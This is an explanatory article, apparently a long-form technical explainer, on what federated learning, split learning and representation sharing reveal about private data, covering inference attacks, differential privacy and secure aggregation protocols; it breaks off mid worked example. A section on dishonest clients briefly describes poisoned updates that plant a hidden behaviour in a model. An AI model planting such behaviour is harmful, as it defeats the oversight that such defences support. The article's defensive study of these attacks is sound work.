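# Federated learning, split learning and shared representations: what each reveals and what privacy costs

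## Three ways to train on data that stays with its owner

Federated learning, split learning and representation sharing train one machine-learning model on data that belongs to several people or organisations, without any of them handing over the original records. The usual alternative is to copy all the data into one data centre, which privacy law, patient consent or commercial caution often rules out. Google researchers introduced the term "federated learning" in 2016 with phone keyboards and photo apps in mind. Split learning came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2018, with hospitals as a main use, and two researchers at the University of Tsukuba published a form of representation sharing in 2019.

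In each method, a client holds the private data, computes a result from its records and sends it to a coordinating server. Depending on the method, the result is a change to the model's weights, the intermediate output of a divided network, or an encoded copy of each record. Privacy depends on what a recipient can work out from these results.

### The parts of a neural network

A neural network is a function built from layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them and applies a simple rule to the results. The weights are the model's parameters, and training means adjusting them.

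A small example network takes a picture of two pixels, with brightness 3 and 1. Its first layer has two units. One has weights 0.5 and −0.5, so its sum is 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. The other has weights 0.1 and 0.2, so its sum is 0.1 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.5. The layer turns negative sums into zero and keeps positive ones unchanged, so its outputs, called activations, are 1 and 0.5. A final layer with weights 1 and 2 combines them into the prediction, 1 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2.

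Suppose this picture's label, the correct answer, is 1. The loss, a penalty for being wrong, is half the squared error here, or 0.5. The gradient lists one slope per weight, which is how fast the loss rises as that weight rises. The chain rule gives these slopes, starting at the last layer and working backwards. For the final weights, the slopes are the error times the activations, (1, 0.5). For the first layer, they are the error times the final weight times the pixel, or (3, 1) for one unit and (6, 2) for the other. Changing each weight by a hundredth of its slope, in the opposite direction, lowers the prediction from 2 to about 1.49 and the loss from 0.5 to about 0.12. Training repeats this step many times on small random batches of examples, which is called stochastic gradient descent.

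The same backward calculation also produces slopes with respect to the activations, which here are (1, 2). Researchers call both lists "the gradient". Federated learning uses the gradient with respect to the weights, which in this network is six numbers however many pictures the client holds. In split learning, the parties pass the gradient with respect to the activations, which is two numbers for every picture. From here on, "cut-layer gradient" means the gradient passed in split learning, and "model update" means whatever a federated client sends.

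### What each design sends

Federated learning sends the model to the data. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) describes a procedure in which a server sends the current model to a random fraction of the clients in each round. Each client trains the model on its own records and returns the result, and the server averages the results, giving more weight to clients with more examples. In the simplest version, each client computes and returns one gradient. In federated averaging, the version that became standard, each client takes many training steps and returns its new weights. The server still has the weights it sent out, so it can obtain each client's model update in either version.

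Split learning divides the network between client and server. Gupta and Raskar (2018), in *Distributed learning of deep neural network over multiple agents*, gave the client the first layers and the server the rest. The client runs each record through its layers and sends the activations from the last of these, the cut layer, to the server with the label. The server finishes the prediction, computes the loss and sends back the gradient at the cut layer, which the client uses to adjust its own layers. By the chain rule, the result matches ordinary training on one machine, provided the starting weights and the order of the data are the same. If there are several clients, they take turns, and each starts by downloading the client-side weights from whichever client trained last. Gupta and Raskar also described a variant in which the client holds the final layers too, so the labels never leave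 it. Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues (2018), in *Split learning for health*, called this the U-shaped configuration and recommended it for sensitive labels such as a patient's disease status. They also proposed an arrangement for institutions that hold different kinds of data on the same patients, such as scans and pathology results.

Representation sharing avoids repeated communication during training. In the scheme proposed in *Data collaboration analysis for distributed datasets* (Imakura and Sakurai, 2019), each institution builds its own encoder, a function that turns a record into a usually shorter list of numbers. It uploads the encoded records with their labels and keeps the encoder secret. Because the encoders differ, the same record would be encoded differently at each institution, so the encoded records can't be pooled directly. The institutions therefore also encode a common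 set of anchor records, which can be public data or random dummies. The server uses the encoded anchors to compute a matrix $G_i$ for each institution $i$, with encoder $f_i$, such that $G_i f_i(x) \approx G_j f_j(x)$, and then trains an ordinary model on the aligned records. The 2019 paper contains no experiments. *FedDCL* (2024) lists extensions to survival analysis and causal inference, and describes the lack of repeated communication as a main advantage. In a simpler variant, every institution uses the same encoder, so no alignment is needed, but the encoder is no longer secret.

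Suppose a client holds 500 images and the model is an image classifier with 10 million parameters. In federated learning, the client sends an update of 10 million numbers, the same length it would be if the client held five images. In split learning, on every pass through the data, the client sends the cut layer's 16,384 outputs for each image, and the server returns a cut-layer gradient of the same length. In representation sharing, the client uploads 768 numbers per image, once. The federated update combines all 500 images, while the other two methods keep a separate entry for each image, but the update still contains 20,000 numbers for every image the client holds.

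### Who is watching

A claim that a system is private means little unless it says from whom. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes four groups of observers: people with access to a client device, people with access to the server, engineers who receive the trained models, and the rest of the world, which may use the model once it is released. It also distinguishes honest-but-curious parties, who follow the protocol but study what they receive, from malicious parties, who depart from the protocol to obtain more information, for example by altering the model.

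| Observer | Federated learning | Split learning | Representation sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest-but-curious server | A client's model update, in each round the client joins | Activations for every image on every pass, with labels in the basic version | One encoding and one label per image, plus the encoded anchor records |
| Malicious server | Updates computed on a model it has altered | Activations from client layers it has steered with false cut-layer gradients | The same as the honest-but-curious server, though it may pick the anchor records |
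| Another client | The shared model before and after each round | The client-side weights, when clients pass them on | The anchor records, but no other client's encodings |
| Server and some clients together | The server's view, minus whatever the colluding clients contributed | Activations and the weights that produced them | Encodings, plus matched pairs of anchor records and their encodings |
| Holder of the finished model | All the weights, or only the model's answers | The same, if both halves ship | A model that works on encodings |

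In federated learning, participants can learn about each other's updates. *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (Melis, Song and colleagues, 2018) points out that a participant can save the shared model after every round and subtract each copy from the next to get the combined update of everyone who took part. Subtracting its own contribution leaves the combined update of the others, or the other participant's exact update if there are only two. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates, does not prevent this because the participant needs only the sum.

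Collusion is most damaging to designs that rely on a secret. Gupta and Raskar argue that their server cannot decode the activations because it does not know the weights of the client's layers. But in their procedure the next client downloads those weights, so a server that controls or colludes with a client can get them. Representation sharing has a similar weakness, because anyone who has both the anchor records and an institution's encodings of them can use the pairs to estimate how to invert the encoder.

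### What an observer might work out

A reconstruction attack tries to rebuild the private input, for instance by recovering a recognisable scan from a hospital's model update. CDEI's *Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024), a UK government post written with the US standards institute NIST, shows two examples of images that researchers recovered from updates. The images recovered by Zhu and colleagues are nearly perfect copies of the training images. The other example, by Hitaj and colleagues, is weaker evidence than the post suggests. Their attack produced handwritten digits resembling the training data, but Melis and colleagues object that one handwritten 9 looks much like any other, so the attack may have shown only what a typical 9 looks like, which can be learned from any useful classifier. Melis and colleagues count an attack as a privacy violation if the attacker learns more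 about the training records than about other members of the same class.

A membership inference attack tests whether a given record was in the training data. If a model was trained on the records of patients with one disease, confirming that a person's record was included reveals their diagnosis. Melis and colleagues ran this attack while participating in the training of a gender classifier on location histories. The attack found every profile that was in the training data, and 99% of the profiles it flagged had been in it.

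In property inference, an attacker tries to learn facts about the training data that are unrelated to the model's task, such as whether the people in a client's photos wear glasses when the model only classifies gender. In another experiment, Melis and colleagues inferred whether a particular person appeared in a batch of training photos, even when half the photos showed other people. The attack scored 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

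Label inference recovers the answers attached to the records. It matters most in split learning between two companies, where one holds the customers' features and the other knows, for example, which customers bought something. The labels leak through the cut-layer gradient. In the two-pixel network, this gradient was the error times the final weights, so its sign shows whether the label lay above or below the prediction. When buyers are rare, a model predicts "no" for almost everybody, so the few customers with large cut-layer gradients are mostly the buyers. *Label Leakage and Protection in Two-party Split Learning* (2021) presents two simple attacks of this general kind that accurately recover yes-or-no labels. *Similarity-based Label Inference Attack against Training and Inference of Split Learning* (2022) assumes an honest-but-curious attacker, which follows the protocol, and notes that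 the victim can hardly detect the attack.

### Differential privacy

Blocking known attacks one at a time gives no assurance about the next one. Differential privacy takes another route and limits what any analysis of a released result, by any method, can show about one contributor. Let $M$ be a randomised procedure, such as a training run, and let $d$ and $d'$ be two datasets that are identical except for one contributor's data. The procedure is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

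$$\Pr[M(d) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(d') \in S] + \delta.$$

The inequality means that one contributor's presence can raise the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, plus a small allowance $\delta$. The factor is about 1.1 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and about 2.7 at $\varepsilon = 1$. At $\varepsilon = 10$ it is about 22,000, and the inequality alone rules out very little. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) recommends a $\delta$ smaller than one divided by the number of records. The bound holds whatever else the attacker knows, even if the attacker supplied all the other data.

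To train a network under this definition, Abadi and colleagues changed two things in each step of stochastic gradient descent. Nobody can say in advance how large one example's gradient of the weights will be, so they clip it: if its length exceeds a limit $C$, they shrink it to length $C$. Then they add random Gaussian noise to the sum. For a batch $B$ in which example $i$ has the weight gradient $g_i$, the step uses

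$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{|B|}\left(\sum_{i \in B} g_i \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right) + z\right), \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I).$$

The six slopes of the two-pixel network form a vector of length about 7.2. With $C = 1$, clipping multiplies each slope by about 0.14. No single picture can then change the sum of the clipped gradients by more than 1, and noise on that scale hides whether the picture was included. Choosing $C$ is a compromise, since a low limit distorts the gradients and a high one requires more noise.

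Every training step uses up some of the privacy budget, so the total has to be tracked. Abadi and colleagues consider 10,000 steps, each on a random 1% of the data, with $\sigma = 4$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$. Using their accounting method, they prove $\varepsilon \approx 1.26$. The best earlier theorem gives 9.34 for the same training run, so a quoted $\varepsilon$ depends partly on how tight the accounting is. A 2025 survey, *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning*, still describes clipping plus noise as the standard technique for deep learning.

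What a quoted $\varepsilon$ means also depends on where the noise is added. Under central differential privacy, the clients trust the server, which adds noise before it releases anything. Under local differential privacy, each client randomises its own message, and the inequality has to hold for that message alone, whatever data the client might have had. OpenDP's *The Local Model*, a guide from an open-source differential privacy project, explains that the local approach protects clients even from a hostile server but makes the combined results less accurate. Avent and colleagues observe that companies have made local privacy work mainly with enormous numbers of clients and reports, up to a billion in a spam classifier at Snap.

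The guarantee also depends on whose data may differ between $d$ and $d'$. Record-level protection hides one record, while user-level protection hides everything that one person or client contributed. In OpenDP's example of a taxi-trip database, trip-level protection hides whether a given trip took place but may still show roughly how often someone rides, whereas person-level protection hides whether they ride at all. If a person can take up to ten trips, trip-level protection needs only a tenth of the noise for the same $\varepsilon$, so a small trip-level $\varepsilon$ can still mean weak protection for the person.

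For the client with 500 images, the gap is very large. The general rule for groups multiplies $\varepsilon$ by the number of records, so a record-level $\varepsilon$ of 1 becomes 500 for the client's whole collection, which is effectively no protection. McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, addressed this problem for phone keyboards, where one user may type the same secret many times. They clipped each user's entire model update instead of each example's gradient, and added the noise after combining the updates. *DP-LAC* (2026) calls this the de facto algorithm for private federated learning. The level also determines which attacks the bound covers. Melis and colleagues note that record-level privacy limits membership inference but not inference about a property that many of a client's records share. User-level privacy limits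 both, but the model failed to train when they tried it with their small groups of participants.

### Keeping data local as a privacy measure

None of the three designs, in its basic form, offers a bound of this kind. The original case for federated learning rested on data minimisation. McMahan, Moore and colleagues argued that an update can never contain more information than the raw data and will generally contain much less. The first claim is a theorem, but it still allows an update to reveal all of the data. They gave a counterexample to the second claim themselves. If a simple text model has one weight per word and the client sends the gradient of those weights, the non-zero entries correspond to exactly the words the user typed. The update from the two-pixel network also reveals its input. Its first-layer slopes were (3, 1) and (6, 2), both multiples of the picture, so anyone who receives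 the update can read off the ratio of the two pixel values without mounting an attack.

Even if the updates were hidden, the finished model could still reveal training data. NIST points out that an observer can sometimes infer training data from a trained model whether or not federated learning produced it, and the CDEI post shows text that researchers extracted from GPT-2, an ordinary language model. The post therefore distinguishes input privacy, which protects the messages during training, from output privacy, which limits what the result reveals. Storing records on the client's own machine does not ensure either one. Avent and colleagues credit federated learning with significant practical improvements over central collection, but write that there is "still no formal guarantee of privacy" in its baseline form. Split learning as Gupta and Raskar described it and representation sharing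 as Imakura and Sakurai described it also lack a formal guarantee, since differential privacy requires deliberate noise and neither procedure adds any.

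## The case for federated learning: the server needs only a sum

The best case for federated learning depends on the server being able to work without access to any single client's model update. The server only averages the updates and applies the result to the shared model, and cryptographic methods can add up private numbers without revealing them to anyone.

McMahan and colleagues started from the principle of focused collection, or gathering only the data a given purpose requires, which a 2012 White House report on consumer privacy had proposed. In their account, the update is the least a client can send to improve one model. It is also short-lived, because the server has no reason to keep an update after applying it. A stored dataset, even an anonymised one, can expose people later when someone joins it with other data. The averaging does not depend on who sent which update, so clients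 could send theirs through an anonymising network such as Tor. McMahan and colleagues accept that users must still trust the server to some extent, but claim that an attacker looking for raw data can attack only the device, instead of the device and the cloud. Avent and colleagues later included the idea in their definition of federated learning, which calls for "focused updates intended for immediate aggregation".

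The design also protects people who only use the model. The server sends the finished model to the phones, so a phone can suggest the next word of a message without the message leaving the phone. In basic split learning, every prediction requires another upload.

### Federated averaging

The server begins with random weights $w_0$. Each round $t$ of federated averaging then has four steps.

1. The server draws a random set $S_t$ of clients, the cohort, and sends them the current weights $w_t$.
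2. Client $k$ splits its $n_k$ examples into batches of size $B$. For each batch $b$ it takes one training step, $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$, where $\nabla \ell$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. It goes through all its data $E$ times.
3. The client returns its new weights, $w_{t+1}^k$.
4. The server computes the weighted average:

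$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n_{S_t}}\, w_{t+1}^k, \qquad n_{S_t} = \sum_{k \in S_t} n_k.$$

With batches of 10 and five passes, a client that holds 500 images takes 250 training steps before it sends anything. With one pass and all the images in a single batch, it takes one step, as in the simplest version. The extra local steps reduce communication. In experiments by McMahan and colleagues, training took 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than with one step per round. They wanted fewer rounds because they expected phones to upload at 1 MB per second or less, and to take part only while charging and on unmetered wi-fi.

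Averaging the weights of two good networks can produce a bad one. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition networks on separate samples of 600 images. The averaged network was bad when the two started from different random weights, but when they started from the same weights, it had a much lower loss on the full training set than either of them. Step 1 meets this condition by giving every client in the cohort the same starting weights.

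The server needs only two totals to compute the average in step 4. Each client multiplies its change in weights by its number of examples and sends the product along with the number. Suppose one client with 100 examples computes an increase of 0.3 for a certain weight, and another with 300 examples computes an increase of 0.1. The products add up to 30 + 30 = 60 and the examples to 400, so the server raises the weight by 60/400 = 0.15. It could do this given only the 60 and the 400, without learning either client's change or number of examples.

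### Masks that cancel

*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) reconstructed nearly every image in a training batch from a single update, which is good reason to hide individual updates. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) introduced the protocol that most later work builds on. With it, a server training a keyboard model may learn that somebody in the cohort typed a certain word, but not who did.

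In a simple example, three clients, A, B and C, have single whole numbers as their updates: 5, 7 and 4. They calculate modulo 100, so 108 becomes 8 and −39 becomes 61. Each pair of clients agrees on a random number that the server does not know: 30 for A and B, 62 for A and C, and 81 for B and C. In each pair, the client that comes first in the alphabet adds the number to its update, and the other subtracts it from its own.

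- A sends 5 + 30 + 62 = 97.
- B sends 7 − 30 + 81 = 58.
- C sends 4 − 62 − 81 = −139, which wraps around to 61.

Each message on its own is a random number between 0 and 99. The messages add up to 216, which wraps around to 16. This is the true sum because each mask is added once and subtracted once.

A real update has millions of entries and needs masks of the same length, one for every other client. Sending those masks would take far more bandwidth than sending the updates. Instead, each client publishes a public key and keeps a matching private key. Two clients can each combine their own private key with the other's public key to get the same secret, a method called Diffie–Hellman key agreement. A pseudorandom generator then expands this short secret into a mask as long as the update.

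Phones often lose their connection, and then the masks no longer cancel. Suppose C agrees on its masks but disconnects before sending its update. The server adds 97 and 58 and gets 55 after wrapping, instead of 12. The excess of 43 comes from the masks A and B share with C (62 + 81 = 143, which wraps to 43). The server can remove it only if it knows C's masks.

Bonawitz and colleagues therefore have each client prepare for the possibility that it drops out. Before anyone sends an update, C uses Shamir secret sharing to split its private key into pieces, so that any $t$ pieces recover the key and $t-1$ pieces give no information about it. For $t = 2$, the secret is the height at which a random straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each piece is one point on the line. Two points determine the line and therefore the secret, but a single point is compatible with every possible secret.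 A and B each hold one piece. When C drops out, they send their pieces to the server, which rebuilds C's key, recomputes 62 and 81, and gets 12.

This repair creates a new danger, because C may only have been slow. If C's message, 61, arrives after the server has rebuilt C's key, the server can add back 62 and 81 and recover C's private value, 4. A malicious server could do the same to any client by falsely reporting that it had dropped out. So each client adds a second mask, which it generates alone from a random seed, and splits that seed into pieces as well.

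| Client | Private number | After pairwise masks | Own mask | Message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 97 | 11 | 8 |
| B | 7 | 58 | 45 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 61 | 28 | 89 |

For each client whose update arrived, the server now asks the other clients for pieces of the seed for that client's own mask. For each client whose update did not arrive, it asks for pieces of that client's private key instead. An honest client never supplies both for the same client.

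When all three messages arrive, they add up to 100, which wraps to 0. Subtracting the three own masks, 84 in total, gives 16 after wrapping. If C drops out, the server adds the other two messages, 8 + 3 = 11, then subtracts A's and B's own masks and the 43 left over from the pairwise masks, which gives 12 after wrapping. If C's message, 89, then arrives late, the server can remove the pairwise masks and get 32, but this is C's number plus C's own mask of 28, and no one will help the server find that mask.

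The protocol takes four exchanges between the clients and the server: public keys, encrypted pieces, masked updates, and the pieces for unmasking. A fifth is needed to protect against a malicious server, which could otherwise tell some clients that C had dropped out and others that it had not, and so collect both kinds of piece. Each client therefore signs the list of survivors it received, and supplies pieces only after seeing enough signatures on the same list.

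The threshold $t$ determines how much collusion the protocol withstands. With 1,000 clients and a threshold of 667, a malicious server that controls 333 clients still learns only a sum that includes inputs from at least 334 honest clients. The protocol also finishes if up to 333 clients drop out.

### What the masks cost

For $n$ clients and updates of $m$ numbers, each client's traffic grows as $n + m$ and its computation as $n^2 + mn$. The server's traffic grows as $n^2 + mn$ and its computation as $mn^2$. Expanding seeds into masks takes almost all the computing time.

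Bonawitz and colleagues compare a client's traffic with what it would send unmasked, assuming 16-bit entries. With 1,024 clients and about a million entries, the client transfers 1.73 times as much. Most of the increase comes from longer entries. The sum of 1,024 numbers of 16 bits needs 26 bits, so every masked entry has to be 26 bits long, which alone accounts for a factor of 1.625. Keys and pieces add the remaining 0.11. With 16,384 clients and the same million entries, the factor rises to 3.62, because the entries grow to 30 bits and there are more keys and pieces. With the same number of clients and 16.8 million entries, it falls to 1.98, because the traffic for keys does not depend on the length of the update. Secure aggregation therefore adds relatively little traffic for large models and relatively more for small models with many clients.

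Dropouts are what burden the server. Bonawitz and colleagues timed the honest-but-curious version on a single processor core, with 100,000 entries per update:

| Clients | No dropouts | 10% drop out | 30% drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.0 s | 62 s | 143 s |
| 1,000 | 4.9 s | 181 s | 414 s |

When a client drops out, the server has to regenerate the mask that client shared with each remaining client. With 1,000 clients and 300 dropouts, the server regenerates 300 × 700 = 210,000 masks of 100,000 numbers each. A client's work took 1.7 seconds in the larger group, on a workstation rather than a phone, and hardly changed with dropouts. Avent and colleagues expect 5% or more of the phones in a round to fail, so the middle column is closer to ordinary operation than the first.

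### From several exchanges to one message

Clients could do less work by sharing masks with a few others instead of with everyone. Bonawitz and colleagues considered this but deferred it, because a malicious server that knows who shares masks with whom could use that knowledge to choose which clients to falsely report as dropped out. In 2020, *Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* presented the first protocol in which each client's traffic and computation grow only as a power of the logarithm of the number of clients. Doubling a large cohort therefore adds little work for each client. The protocol, known as SecAgg+, is in general use. Flower, an open-source framework for federated learning, offers both it and the 2017 original, according to its guide *Secure Aggregation Protocols*.

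Other protocols aim to reduce different parts of the overhead. According to *DisAgg* (2026), FastSecAgg (2020) uses a faster form of secret sharing but provides weaker privacy and tolerates fewer dropouts. LightSecAgg (2022) has the server reconstruct the remaining clients' combined mask in one step, instead of handling each dropout separately. Flamingo (2023) does the setup once for many training rounds and relies on a small committee of clients to help remove the masks.

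Waiting for clients to check in proved harder to eliminate than the arithmetic. With pairwise masks, all the clients must know of one another before any of them can send an update. *Willow* (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of phones that check in at ten per second. Gathering 10,000 of them takes more than 15 minutes, and the first may well have left before the last arrive. Flamingo avoids the wait by fixing each round's participants in advance, but a large share of them must then be online when their round comes.

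In Willow, each client sends one message at any time and can then disconnect. The message contains the client's update, encrypted with a fresh random key, and that key, encrypted with a committee's public key. Both kinds of encryption allow addition, so the server can add the encrypted updates to get the total update, encrypted under the sum of the keys. It also adds the encrypted keys to get that sum in encrypted form. The committee decrypts only the sum of the keys, and the server uses it to decrypt the total update. The keys are short regardless of the model's size, so the committee's work does not grow with the length of the update. The clients' privacy holds as long as most committee members are honest.

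Without a further safeguard, one dishonest client could expose another client's key. If it saw the encrypted keys of everyone except a victim who had yet to report, it could add them up, reverse the sign and submit the result as its own key. All the other keys would then cancel, and the total that the committee decrypts would be the victim's key. Each client therefore has to attach a proof that it knows the key it encrypted, and these proofs are Willow's main computational burden. A client takes up to 1.8 seconds to produce one, though it can do so before it has any data. The server takes about 0.4 seconds to check each proof, whereas all of the server's work in Flamingo takes roughly 2.5 milliseconds per client. The server can check the proofs in parallel as they arrive, and Bell-Clark and colleagues put the computing cost of a million-client sum at less than 50 cents. For an update of 100,000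 entries, a client uploads 494 KB.

A malicious server could also present one client's key as the total and ask the committee to decrypt it. Willow assigns a group of verifiers to check that the decrypted sum counts each client at most once, and their work grows in proportion to the number of clients. *WillowFold* (Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2026) makes this work grow only logarithmically. For 8 million clients, the verifiers check a proof of less than 60 KB in under a second. *WillowFold* also closes a gap in Willow's security proof, which relied on too weak a property of the clients' proofs to rule out the cancelling attack.

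*OPA* (2024), a rival one-message protocol, removes the committee's setup phase, so committee members also communicate only once per round. *DisAgg* argues that OPA requires heavy computation from both clients and server, and instead has a small committee of clients do the adding.

Google has used secure aggregation at scale for years. Gascón and Raykova (2026), in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, write that the company deployed two generations of it, but that its spread was limited because phones had to stay online through several exchanges. In May 2026 they announced a one-message protocol for measuring how well Android's on-device safety filters work, a simpler task than training a model. To train its keyboard models, Google has moved to a system in which phones upload encrypted data to protected server hardware.

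### What a total can reveal

Secure aggregation hides who contributed what, but the server still sees the total, and so does anyone who compares successive versions of the model. *Cronus* (2019) notes that an attacker can run membership inference on the combined update just as on a single one. The attacker then learns that a record was in some client's data, but not which client's, and this can be enough to reveal a diagnosis. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi say that this is why developers typically combine secure aggregation with differential privacy.

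*FPLIER* (2026), a federated tool for analysing biological pathways, describes secure aggregation and added noise as complementary protections. It uses secure aggregation without noise, in settings that looked safe in experiments, but those experiments covered only the attacks its developers tried.

A total can also reveal facts about one client. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) shows that a server that follows the protocol can often still attribute a confidential property to a particular client. The server knows who took part in each round, so it can compare the totals from rounds that included the client with the totals from rounds that did not. This requires the client to take part repeatedly. According to Avent and colleagues, a phone usually contributes to a given model only once, because the server draws each cohort from millions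 of devices. But if a server picks a few hospitals per round from a group of twenty, each hospital will take part repeatedly.

Cohort size matters for the same reason. Avent and colleagues give a typical range of 50 to 5,000 phones per round, but only 2 to 100 participants in a project between organisations. With only two participants, the total hides neither from the other. The total from three hospitals may still mix thousands of patient records, so no single record stands out more than it would in the update of one large hospital. But anything unusual about one hospital's patients as a group must come from one of the three, and each hospital can rule itself out. The same protocol therefore protects a phone owner among thousands much better than it protects an institution among a handful.

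### A server that breaks the rules

The security proofs for secure aggregation cover how updates are added, but not the model the server sends out beforehand. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (2021) shows that a malicious server can exploit this gap by sending different models to different clients. The attacks work for any number of clients, and would work even if a fully trusted party added the updates.

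Such an attack can succeed against the two-pixel network, whose first layer turns negative sums into zero. Suppose the server sends every client except the victim a version whose first-layer weights are all −1. Brightness is never negative, so no picture can produce a positive sum. Both units then output zero, all six slopes of the weight gradient are zero, and these clients return updates of zero. The victim receives the normal model and returns a normal update, so the server's sum of a thousand updates is just the victim's update.

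A simple defence against this trick is for each client to mix a fingerprint of the model it received into the seeds for its pairwise masks. Clients with different models then produce masks that don't cancel, and the server gets noise. The fingerprint does not help if the server sends everyone the same altered model, but then anyone who obtains a copy can examine it. *Client-specific Property Inference* argues more generally that active attacks are either preventable or leave evidence. That evidence deters attacks only if someone looks for it. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, concede that in Google's earlier system phone owners could, with substantial effort, inspect the software on their own devices, but had no way to verify what ran on Google's servers.

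A malicious server can also fill the cohort with fake clients. If it controls 999 of 1,000 participants, it can subtract their updates from the total to recover the remaining one. Bonawitz and colleagues rely on a public registry of clients' identities and keys to prevent the server from impersonating other people's devices. This protection depends on who can add identities to the registry, since anyone who can add invented ones can still outnumber the honest clients. Bell-Clark and colleagues consider a registry of ordinary clients unrealistic when phones come and go, so Willow does without one. Its verifiers can count the contributions but cannot tell a real phone from an invented one. They propose mitigating this with differential privacy, which still protects a client when all the others are fake. The one-message protocols are therefore weaker against fake clients than the original, but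 easier to run.

### Clients that break the rules

Masking protects dishonest clients along with honest ones. A client that wants to damage the model, or plant a hidden behaviour in it, can submit a poisoned update that the server cannot inspect, as Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledged in 2017. If the total is obviously wrong, the server can discard it and repeat the round with other clients, but a client that merely doubles its true values would be hard to catch. In principle each client could attach a cryptographic proof that its numbers lie in the permitted range, but with the techniques available at the time, one such proof would have taken more resources than the entire protocol.

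More efficient proofs have since made range checks practical. ACORN (2023) added these checks to the pairwise-mask approach, and OPA also validates inputs. *Armadillo* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2025) also addresses sabotage of the protocol itself, where a few clients send malformed messages to prevent the server from learning the total. If the number of colluding malicious clients does not exceed a set limit, they can influence the result only by misreporting their values within the permitted range.

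A range check limits how far one client can push the model in a round, but a poisoned update of ordinary size passes it. The usual defences against this compare the clients' updates with one another, for example by taking the median of each entry instead of the average, or by discarding updates that point in an unusual direction. A server that receives only the sum cannot make these comparisons.

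## The case for split learning: a small client and a divided model

Secure aggregation can hide a client's model update, but the client must first store and train the whole model to compute that update, which many devices can't do. In split learning, the client runs only the first layers, often a small part of the network, and a server with powerful hardware runs the rest. This also lets the owner of a valuable model keep most of it secret, whereas a federated server sends every client a full copy. Gupta and Raskar's design required the party with the supercomputer to control the network's architecture and keep some of the parameters needed to make predictions.

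### What training demands of a device

To train a language model with 7 billion parameters, a device has to store more than the weights. For each parameter, *MegaTrain* (2026) counts 2 bytes for the weight, 2 for its gradient, and 8 for two running averages kept by Adam, a common training algorithm. These 12 bytes per parameter add up to 84 GB, not including activations. Geng, Chen and Luo (2026), in *Just Talk Once*, use a rule of thumb of 16 GB per billion parameters, which gives 112 GB. The phones in their experiments have 8 GB of memory.

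Training methods that use less memory narrow the gap. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, so the device needs no slopes or running averages for the frozen part. Yao and Li, in *Is Split Learning Privacy-Preserving for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models?*, put the memory requirement for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 at over 28 GB with LoRA, and at 10 GB with QLoRA, which also compresses the frozen weights. A hospital with one good graphics card could therefore fine-tune the whole model and join a federated project, but a phone still could not. This makes the memory argument for split learning much stronger for phones than for institutions.

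Llama 2 has a table that turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers, followed by 32 similar blocks of about 200 million parameters each. A client that holds the table and the first two blocks has about 540 million parameters. Training all of them takes about 6.4 GB, at 12 bytes per parameter. If the client freezes them and adds LoRA, the frozen weights take up 1.1 GB, at 2 bytes each, and the added matrices take up very little.

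Measurements on a smaller model show savings of this order. *Towards Straggler-Resilient Split Federated Learning* (2025) reports that fine-tuning OPT-1.3B, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, requires peak client memory of 8.02 GB with federated averaging, 5.64 GB with federated LoRA and 1.05 GB with the paper's own split method. Splitting accounts for only part of the reduction, because the method also avoids the backward calculation. It instead estimates slopes by making small random changes to the weights and measuring how the loss changes.

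This second saving matters because an ordinary split client has to store its layers' intermediate outputs until the cut-layer gradient arrives. Lnu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *HOSL* that this storage largely cancels the benefit of splitting. They trained the client with random nudges and the server in the ordinary way. This reduced the client's memory use by a factor of up to 3.7, and accuracy differed from the ordinary method's by 0.20% to 4.23%.

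The client also does far less arithmetic. When 100 clients trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, Vepakomma and colleagues counted 0.15 trillion operations per client with split learning and 29.4 trillion with federated learning, about 190 times as many.

*Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons to divide a language model: the participant lacks the hardware, or the owner refuses to release the weights. The resulting secrecy protects the owner more than the participant. If training starts from a published model, the server usually knows the client's starting weights as well as its own, and Yao and Li assume that it does.

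### One training step, message by message

If we cut the two-pixel network after its first layer, the client holds the four first-layer weights and the server holds the final weights, 1 and 2. One training step goes as follows.

1. The client runs the picture, with brightness 3 and 1, through its layer and gets the activations 1 and 0.5.
2. It sends the two activations to the server with the label, 1.
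3. The server computes the prediction, 2, and the error, 1. From these it works out the gradient of its own weights, (1, 0.5), and the cut-layer gradient, (1, 2).
4. It sends the cut-layer gradient to the client and changes its own weights to 0.99 and 1.995.
5. The client multiplies each slope it received by the pixel values. This gives (3, 1) and (6, 2), the gradient of its own weights, and it adjusts them accordingly.

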